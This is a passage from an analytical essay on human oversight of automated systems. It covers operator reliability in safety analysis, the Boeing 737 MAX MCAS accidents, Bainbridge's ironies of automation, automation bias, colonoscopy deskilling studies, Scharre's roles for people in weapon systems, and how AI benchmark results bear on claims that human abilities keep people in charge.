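The operator can also appear elsewhere in the tree, because a wrong temperature setting could have raised the pressure. The consultancy paper *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) makes the same distinction in process-industry terms, where a person can be the initiating event, which starts an accident, or an independent protection layer, which stops it.

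### How much credit an operator earns

A company that counts its operator as a protection layer cannot claim any failure rate it likes. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article that draws on industry guidance, lists four conditions:

- The operator who responds is not the person who caused the problem.
- She can finish the corrective action in the time available.
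- The alarm is clear, the response is in writing, and she has the training and competence to carry it out.
- The company has evidence that she can reliably notice the problem and act in time.

Even then, the article gives a typical limit of a tenfold reduction in risk, which means assuming that the operator fails at least one time in ten. A company can claim more only if a human reliability analysis supports it. The invented 10% for the plant operator is therefore the lowest failure rate her employer could normally assume without such an analysis. If her own wrong setting caused the pressure to rise, her employer could claim no risk reduction from her.

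*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* is guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It classes an alarm function that reduces risk more than tenfold as a safety instrumented system, the same category as automatic shutdown equipment. The relevant standard, BS EN 61511, allows an operator to be part of such a system. But the HSE does not specify how reliable a company should assume the operator to be, and it cautions that methods for assessing human reliability require experts and that people can make mistakes when using them.

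*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that many safety practitioners struggle to decide how much credit to give an alarm when a person has to respond to it. The tenfold limit is a rough answer, but engineers can use it without knowing the operator's exact failure rate.

### When the machine improves and the checker gets worse

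Unlike the plant operator, who responds to an alarm, a person who checks a machine's outputs often has to notice errors without one. Her miss rate is the share of the machine's errors that she fails to catch. If every missed error causes harm, the rate of harm is the machine's error rate multiplied by her miss rate.

In an invented example, a machine errs once in 100 cases and the person misses 10% of its errors, so harm occurs once in 1,000 cases. Developers then make the machine ten times more accurate, but the person's miss rate rises to 60%, so harm falls by less than the tenfold it would have if the miss rate had stayed the same.

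| | Machine errors per 10,000 cases | Miss rate | Harmful errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Improved machine, same miss rate | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Improved machine, higher miss rate | 10 | 60% | 6 |

The machine improved tenfold, but harmful errors fell by less than half, from 10 to 6. If the machine had improved only fivefold, the same rise in the miss rate would have increased harmful errors from 10 to 12.

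The gain shrinks because the machine's error rate and the checker's miss rate are not independent. People who seldom see an error tend to watch less closely, but the miss rate can rise even if the checker is as careful as before. Suppose the original machine makes 100 errors, 90 obvious and 10 subtle, and the checker misses 4 of the obvious ones and 6 of the subtle ones, for a miss rate of 10%. If the developers then remove all the obvious errors, she still misses 6 of the 10 that remain, and her miss rate rises to 60%.

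Multiplying the two rates is still correct as long as the miss rate is the one for the machine in use. Swain and Guttmann likewise say that errors in their trees come from a wrong estimate on a branch, not from the multiplication. An engineer who kept using the old machine's 10% would predict one harmful error in 10,000 cases, when the actual number would be six.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the same arithmetic to defend imperfect AI. He was responding to researchers who called current models unsafe for laboratory work because they identified at most 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that a model can be useful as a second check on a person. If the person spots 80% of hazards and the model spots 70%, he calculates, both miss only 6% of them. If the person is tired on a night shift and spots half of the hazards, both miss 15%.

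Those figures hold only if the person's misses and the model's are unrelated. With the same 80% and 70%, the share of hazards that both miss could be anywhere from zero, if the model catches everything the person misses, to 20%, if it catches none of those hazards and so adds nothing. Radpour accepts that the greatest danger comes when errors become correlated, for instance because people defer uncritically to a wrong answer. He expects little correlation when the model only advises, since software does not get tired or distracted. That is plausible, but he does not measure it. His calculation also keeps the person's score at 80% after the model is introduced, although he acknowledges that people can become complacent.

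### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX 8, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had assessed the design.

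Both accidents involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier models, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. To counteract this, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from either was enough to activate it.

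A pilot could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would move the stabilizer again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabilizer, after which the pilots had to adjust it by hand. In Baum and Laux's terms, the pilots were on the loop, because MCAS acted without them and they could override it.

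#### What Boeing assumed

Boeing had to classify how dangerous it would be if MCAS acted when it should not. It chose "major", meaning that the event was unlikely and might make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. The two more serious categories were "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines how much protection the design, the procedures and the pilots' training must provide.

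Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the force they had to exert on the controls.
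- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures that they had learned by heart.

Boeing also had pilots test the failure in a flight simulator. The simulator moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the nose drop, felt heavier controls and watched the trim wheel turn. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the other warnings the same fault would set off.

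FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond appropriately if, among other conditions, the manufacturers had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing in effect assumed a pilot failure rate of zero, whereas process engineers would not normally assume a rate below one in ten for an operator answering a clear alarm. Swain and Guttmann had warned analysts in 1980 against this mistake of assuming that people always follow their instructions.

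#### What the crews faced

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the accident, with a different crew. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. At takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and kept shaking for the entire flight. The speed and altitude readings on the left disagreed with those on the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it several times before noticing that the aircraft was adjusting the stabilizer by itself. The captain turned off the stabilizer motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

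On the next flight, the crew had the same shaking column and conflicting readings. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew used the switches on the control wheel to bring it back up. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS did not operate, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push, but did not fully counter the last few.

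After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to turn off the stabilizer motor with the cutout switches and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed those switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them soon after the second nose-down movement. But the stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The data show two brief electric adjustments about 32 seconds before the crash, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds after those adjustments, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the nose dropped.

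The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB said that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigators in each country. It criticised the assumptions instead. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said, in remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, that there was "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced.

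The faulty sensor caused that gap by making MCAS push the nose down and by producing alerts that made it harder for the pilots to work out what was happening. The safeguard was therefore most likely to fail when it was needed. An engineer whose fault tree treated "MCAS acts wrongly" and "pilots do not correct it" as independent events would have made the same error as the analyst who treats two gauges as unrelated after one technician has calibrated both with faulty equipment.

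The pilots had the authority to override MCAS and the skill to fly without it, but they lacked a clear indication of which problem to deal with first. Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The case is strong evidence against assuming that a person with abilities the machine lacks will also have the information to use them. It also shows that including someone in a calculation can affect her, even though it does not change how she works. Because Boeing counted on the pilots to respond correctly, it could give MCAS a lower hazard rating and design it with less protection.

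#### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. In two of them, it asked the FAA to require Boeing and the makers of all other US-certified airliners to redo any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The new assessments would have to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and the manufacturers would have to change designs, procedures or training where necessary. In another, the NTSB asked the FAA to notify regulators abroad.

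Two more recommendations concerned how manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had found in 2002 that no method existed to estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular aircraft design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but that certification did not require them. It asked the FAA to develop such methods and then write them into its rules. The last two asked for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which of several alerts to deal with first, and for a requirement to install those systems.

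Boeing changed MCAS itself. According to the FAA's account, reported by Air101 (2019), the revised software would read both sensors and would not operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It would also act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. These changes reduce how often pilots must rescue the aircraft, whatever the pilots' failure rate.

### Whether a person has a failure rate

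Some researchers think engineers should not assign failure rates to people at all. The best known are Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who set out an alternative in their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine that together keep a process under control. Hollnagel and Woods argue that it makes little sense to divide such a system into parts and measure each one, because the person's actions depend on the machine's and vice versa.

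Unlike a valve, a person compensates for her own unreliability by checking again, asking a colleague or slowing down. When she is busy, she also takes shortcuts, which mostly do no harm. On this view, the same adjustments explain why work usually goes well and why it occasionally goes wrong, so an analyst cannot isolate a tendency to fail and give it a number.

Hollnagel's model of control describes how such behaviour changes with the situation. Someone with plenty of time can plan ahead or follow a procedure. She may start reacting to whatever stands out, and eventually act almost at random, as time runs out, her goals multiply and her actions fail to have the expected effect. The objection gets some support from the two Lion Air crews, who flew the same aircraft with the same fault. One crew switched off the motor and adjusted the stabilizer by hand, while the other kept countering MCAS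 with the switches on the control wheel.

Engineers can reply that probabilities are meant to describe varied behaviour. Nobody knows in advance which crew will be on duty, so a designer still has to estimate how many crews in a hundred would cope. THERP also allows for circumstances, since its probabilities depend on earlier events and working conditions. Hollnagel himself developed a human reliability method, CREAM, from his model of control. He therefore objects to a fixed rate that ignores the situation, not to all estimates.

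A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, must also establish how much protection is enough. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends identifying the harms a system could cause, quantifying them, and working out from this how dependable the system has to be. If the system depends on a person, leaving her out of the calculation does not remove that dependence. Swain and Guttmann argued that ignoring human error, or making unrealistic assumptions about it, could lead to dangerous conclusions. The 737 MAX supports their argument, because an assumption that pilots would respond correctly took the place of an estimated failure rate.

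They also point out that a rough number can be good enough. In the Reactor Safety Study, analysts varied their estimates of human error substantially and found that the failure probabilities of some large subsystems hardly changed. In such cases the operator's exact failure rate makes no practical difference. Where the result does change, the plant's safety depends on a figure nobody knows well, and it is safer to redesign the plant to depend less on the operator.

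The disagreement is about whether an analyst can foresee the conditions that matter. Past results are a reasonable guide for a technician who calibrates the same gauges every month. The objection of Hollnagel and Woods is strongest for a crew in an emergency that nobody has simulated, where a failure rate is little more than a guess. A person who checks an AI system falls between these cases. Researchers can measure her miss rate by planting errors for her to find, but the result applies to one version of the system and one way of working with it, so they have to measure it again each time the developers improve the system.

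## What happens to a person's role when a machine takes over tasks

A person who checks a machine can get worse at the job as the machine improves, partly because automation changes her own work. The argument that automation decides a person's role starts from such changes. Its first premise is that when a machine takes over a person's tasks, the machine's needs define her remaining work, so she becomes a component.

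In a 1983 paper, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the tasks left to operators in automated process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her paper supports the first half of the premise, because the operators she describes do the tasks that the machine's design leaves to them. The second half follows less easily, since one of those tasks is to correct the machine.

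### The tasks that designers leave behind

A designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. First, designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Second, operators are left with whatever the designer does not know how to automate. They may end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them.

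A plant operator who opens a valve when the high-pressure alarm sounds is a component in the causal sense. If the designers later install a valve that opens by itself, she stops being a component for that task.

Bainbridge thought some leftover tasks should not go to a person. If a computer gives an operator instructions and she only carries them out, she is acting as a transducer, a device that turns one kind of signal into another, and the computer could just as well activate a more reliable device.

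Bainbridge found that automation leaves people with two general oversight tasks. They check that the automatic system works correctly and, when it does not, they take over or call someone more experienced. But her main argument is that a person who only watches a process gradually loses the ability to do either task.

### Taking over from the machine

Physical skills fade when people do not use them, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may perform like an inexperienced one. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing above and below the target.

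Suppose the temperature controller fails and the plant operator has to take over by hand. She can no longer predict the effect of each adjustment, so she has to wait and see. If the temperature then goes wrong, she cannot easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or she misjudged her last adjustment. She also has to correct her own mistakes while controlling a process that probably needs unusual treatment. Bainbridge concluded that someone who takes over should be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to leave her less skilled and busier.

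Operators' knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and operators learn how a process behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run plants by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information.

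Operators can use simulators to practise only for faults that engineers can foresee. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, so companies expect operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

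Bainbridge's explanation is convincing, but she offered little direct evidence that operators' skills decline. The studies she cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, and she reported no measurements of the same operators before and after automation.

### Watching for rare failures

People seem to be bad at monitoring, even though it looks easier than taking over because the operator only has to notice that something is wrong. The evidence comes from a long line of experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention. In the best-known one, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and to report when it made a double step. Bainbridge concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an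 hour.

Industrial plants need automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Operators are unlikely to, because they do not monitor equipment closely when it has worked well for a long time. A classic remedy is to make them log the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a vessel is slowly losing heat, a controller that keeps turning up the heating will hold the temperature on target. The operator may see nothing wrong until the heater reaches its limit, when it is too late for a small correction.

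Even an operator who pays perfect attention cannot fully check some decisions. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator can, and then asks her to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer works faster than she does and considers more factors, she cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed it because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why her judgment should prevail.

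Some decisions are hard to make but easy to check. The plant operator may be unable to work out the cheapest schedule for a week's production, but she can see at once if the computer has put two batches in the same vessel. Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for decisions like these. Her objection applies best when checking a decision takes as much skill as making it.

### The substitution myth

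In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation qualitatively changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore reject the Fitts list and the substitution myth, the idea that automation simply removes some tasks and leaves the rest of the job unchanged. They think designers should instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

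Colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera, is an example. Some hospitals use AI software that marks possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment with recorded examinations in which the software also changed how viewers searched the image. Their eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance when it was on.

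Automation can also create new tasks. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) analysed what designers of websites and apps write about AI, using more than 120 articles, 62 Reddit posts and 1,575 comments. Many of the designers expected AI to take over repetitive work and leave them more time for strategy and creativity. One was sceptical that it saved any time, because someone has to verify what it produces. These are opinions rather than measurements of anyone's work, but verifying a machine's output is a real task that exists only because the machine now does some of the work.

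Dekker and Woods therefore support a weaker claim than the first premise. They hold that automation changes a person's work, which could turn her into a component or into something else.

### Following the machine's output

A person who is paying attention can still follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simple simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and all had instruments they could check. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to point out than students without it did, and they often followed its advice when the instruments showed it was wrong.

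During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security think tank, Paul Scharre (2016) blames both deadly incidents partly on operators who trusted the automation too much.

In the first incident, the system misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also failed. The Army then kept Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. Before the second incident, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator then brought the battery to "ready", but it was in automatic firing mode, so it fired immediately and its missile hit the F/A-18.

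The two incidents made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. The first fits automation bias well. The second also involved a misunderstanding, since the operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. He may have thought it would wait for his order to fire, but bringing it to "ready" allowed it to fire without a further order. In the terms of the causal test, he probably thought he was a gate on each shot when he was a switch.

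People do not always trust machines too much. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the work when they were not busy, but overrode it much more often when they were. If people relied on machines mainly to save effort, one would expect the opposite. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found that polyp-detection software did not help experienced doctors find more polyps. They suggest that some of these doctors may have disliked the software and made little use of it. Some had complained about its sound signal.

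An overseer can fail by accepting a machine's errors or by rejecting its correct outputs. Only the first kind of failure supports the view that automation makes people work like components.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Bainbridge's claim that unused skills decline is easier to test in colonoscopy than in a chemical plant, because hospitals record what doctors find. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

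Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the software.

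The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Growths that are more advanced are more likely to matter to a patient, and the doctors found these at about the same rate before the introduction (0.062 per examination) and after it (0.063). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they are not evidence that the doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths.

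The study was observational, so something other than the software could have caused the decline. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Zhou notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find, and that it is unclear whether the trial had assigned all the patients in the second period at random. Zhou adds that the doctors' overall rate of 25.7% was below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors who find more. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

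*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians. It adds that three-month periods in a single country do not rule out seasonal changes.

Pedersen and colleagues tested for skill loss in a preplanned trial at three clinics in Norway from November 2021 to June 2025. Thirteen doctors each worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they do not need a laboratory test.

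| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations compared, all without AI | 795 before its introduction, 648 after | 1,753 before its introduction, 1,521 after its removal |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection rate afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Use of AI during the second period | On some days | None |

The inexperienced doctors' detection rate in Norway rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while the software was on. It was 36.3% after the software was removed, but about the same as at the start once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Three of the experienced doctors did worse at the end than at the start, and three did better.

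The two studies do not directly contradict each other. When the Polish doctors' unassisted performance fell, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the software. If so, the effect may be closer to a habit than a lost skill. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen might search less thoroughly on days without them, but recover after a while without them.

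The experienced doctors in Norway may also have lost no skill simply because they never relied on the software, which had not improved their results. The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Some of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations after the software was removed, and the trial lasted so long that ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

On this evidence, skill loss from medical AI is plausible but not established. Even temporary loss would matter for oversight, because a doctor who is meant to catch what the software misses has to search well while the software is in use, and the Polish doctors' unassisted performance fell during that period.

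If doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it, this could also distort how researchers measure its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. According to Zhou, they also ask whether part of such gains could come from this decline in doctors' unaided performance. Zhou considers that explanation hard to support without examining how each trial chose its doctors.

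### Promotion to supervisor

Some people see the same changes as a promotion, in which the machine takes the routine work and the person sets goals and handles exceptions. Liu and Xu hold that automation turns operators into supervisors, and in Marx's later passage the worker becomes a watchman and regulator. The designers in the study by Shukla and colleagues hoped for something similar.

Bainbridge cites a few studies that suggest a supervisor's job can be a good one. In one, pilots reported planning more during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it gave them time to think. But they reported planning less in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. In another study, operators who could control their process well reported less stress and better health, whether they controlled it by hand or through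 adequate automation.

Operators did not always want the job of monitoring an automated system. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought monitoring could be one of the worst kinds of work, because it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives operators no opportunity to acquire or keep the skills they need for that responsibility.

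The causal test supports part of the promotion thesis. Once a machine performs a whole task without needing human action, the only role left is for someone who can correct or stop it. A person is more likely to be a component in the causal sense when the process is only partly automated, as with the plant operator who has to open the valve.

A machine can also take over the supervisor's tasks and leave the workers' tasks to people. Scharre recommends "centaur" teams, in which people and machines share the work and people keep the key decisions. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* instead predicts that soldiers will increasingly fight "at the direction of machines". That forecast may be wrong, but a soldier who goes where software sends him has not become its supervisor, however much of the army's work it has taken over.

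### When the power to correct is only a title

A person whose job is to correct a machine has real authority if she can change the result when the machine is wrong. To do that, she has to notice the error in time, know what to do about it, and be able to carry out her decision. If she can't, she is a supervisor in title only. Her miss rate is a good measure of how much real authority she has, since someone who misses every error changes nothing.

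Stock trading shows how people can keep formal authority over a system that acts too fast for them to control. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US regulators at first concluded that an automated program had started the fall by completing in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken hours, and that high-frequency trading algorithms had then driven prices down. Others have disputed the details. Scharre writes that people supervise the market in principle, but the algorithms can do a great deal of damage before anyone reacts. Regulators responded with automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly, which gives people back some of the time they need.

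The Patriot operators had more authority than the traders' supervisors, though less than they needed. They did not prevent either mistaken shot, but they oversaw the system as a whole fairly well, because they quickly regained control afterwards and stopped the batteries from firing again. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot, with nobody to halt it, could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

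A person without formal authority can also affect the outcome. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

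Soviet doctrine treated Petrov as a component who would pass on the machine's warning, but he acted as an overseer and may have averted a disaster. An organisation cannot be sure that people will stay in the roles it assigns them. It is probably more common, though, for someone whose job is to oversee a machine to only pass on its results.

### Three roles in a weapon system

Scharre avoids asking whether a person is simply in charge of a weapon. He separates three roles that people now play in choosing and attacking targets:

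- The essential operator is someone without whom the weapon cannot attack accurately and effectively.
- The moral agent judges whether the use of force is appropriate, for example whether destroying a target is worth the harm to civilians.
- The fail-safe can step in to change or stop the weapon's operation if it begins to fail or circumstances change.

One person can serve as essential operator, moral agent and fail-safe. On 17 April 1999, during the war over Kosovo, the crews of two US F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. A weapons officer in one of the aircraft guided a missile by remote control, using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. He was the essential operator because he had to guide the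 missile. He acted as a moral agent when he decided not to risk hitting a church, and as a fail-safe when he diverted the missile.

A satellite-guided bomb would not need a person to steer it. Scharre points out that the crew could still judge the target and call off the attack, as long as they could see the target and send the bomb a command in flight. Airline pilots similarly serve largely as a fail-safe, since automation does most of the flying. In a hospital, machines keep a patient on life support alive, but people decide whether to continue treatment.

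Automating the essential operator's work does not automate the other two roles. Scharre expects those to be much harder to automate, because people have moral and legal responsibility and can respond flexibly to events nobody planned for. Many people who no longer help operate a machine could therefore still help oversee it.

But losing the first role can make the other two harder to perform. The weapons officer saw the church because he was steering the missile through its camera. If satellite guidance had replaced him, he might have had no picture, or no reason to look at it. Bainbridge made the same point about process plants, writing that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. Scharre acknowledges that people need enough time to act as moral agents and fail-safes, and that the pressures that lead armies to automate a weapon may not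 allow that much time.

An operator can be essential because a system needs her skill or, in the causal sense, because it will not act without her. The US military's C-RAM system protects bases by shooting down rockets and mortar shells. It tracks them automatically and avoids firing on friendly aircraft. Scharre says it could, in theory, complete an engagement safely by itself, but its designers require an operator to check each target and press a button before it fires. This operator is essential only in the causal sense, whereas Scharre uses the word for operators whose skill the system needs.

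Automating a person's skilled work and removing the need for her approval are separate decisions. An army can automate the aiming of a weapon and still require a person's approval to fire, as the US military did with C-RAM. At least 30 countries have similar defensive systems with a mode that fires without waiting for approval, so the operator can only intervene to stop it. Scharre considers this mode riskier because the weapon could fire several mistaken shots before anyone stops it, but he accepts that people may be too slow to approve each shot during a heavy attack.

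Giving an operator a button does not guarantee oversight. Scharre warns that operators who trust the automation as much as the Patriot crews did would be in the loop "in name only". He wants training that makes operators exercise judgment and a culture that holds people responsible for the weapon's actions.

### What is left of the premise

The first premise is true of people who do the tasks that a machine needs but cannot do. The machine's design determines those tasks, and the process cannot work without someone to do them, so these people are components in the causal sense. Whether they also work without judgment depends on the task. The plant operator needs little judgment to open a valve when an alarm sounds, and the C-RAM operator needs more to check that a target is a rocket.

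When a machine can do a whole task and nobody has to approve its actions, the person who used to do the task is no longer a working part of it. She may remain as a moral agent or a fail-safe if she has the power to intervene. Whether she can correct the machine well depends on her attention, her skills and the time she has, and automation can reduce all three.

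## Whether human abilities that AI lacks keep people in charge

A person who can stop a machine must also be able to tell when it is wrong. According to the argument's second premise, people can do this wherever AI cannot match complex human capacities, so they remain overseers in those areas. Fitts and colleagues named judgment as one such capacity in 1951. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a longer list for modern AI.

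Bloomfield and Rushby described human cognition as combining learning and memory in real time with reasoning, analogy, abstraction, generalisation and planning. It also draws on many senses at once, including smell, touch and vibration, which gives people a wide awareness of their situation. AI in 2024 had limited versions of some of these abilities, but they were poorly integrated and usually depended on narrow sensors. It generally lacked metacognition, or thinking about thinking, which Bloomfield and Rushby considered necessary for long-term planning and for coping with uncertain surroundings.

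Bloomfield and Rushby give the list in a passage on why human supervisors may fail. Because people and AI systems have different abilities, they build different models of the world and interpret the same inputs differently. As a result, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote, "humans may be poor judges of automation behavior and vice versa". The second premise treats this difference in abilities as the reason people can oversee AI, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it makes oversight harder. They would rather surround AI with simpler, conventional safeguards that engineers fully understand.

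The abilities on the list can also mislead the people who have them. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and the cabin filled with smoke. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the pilots knew earlier models of the 737, in which the cabin ventilation was on the right engine. They noticed the smoke, reasoned by analogy with those aircraft that the trouble was on the right, and shut down the good engine, although several instruments correctly pointed to the left one. The damaged engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth in England.

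### How the list has aged

Part of Bloomfield and Rushby's list is now out of date. One way to check it is with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test exploration, building a model of the surroundings, choosing goals, and planning and carrying out actions. These abilities overlap with the learning, generalisation and planning on the list.

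When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

These scores measure how efficiently a model played, not the share of games it solved. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a good human beginner needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level, however quickly it computes them. A low score can therefore mean that a model found the answer but used many more moves than the person did.

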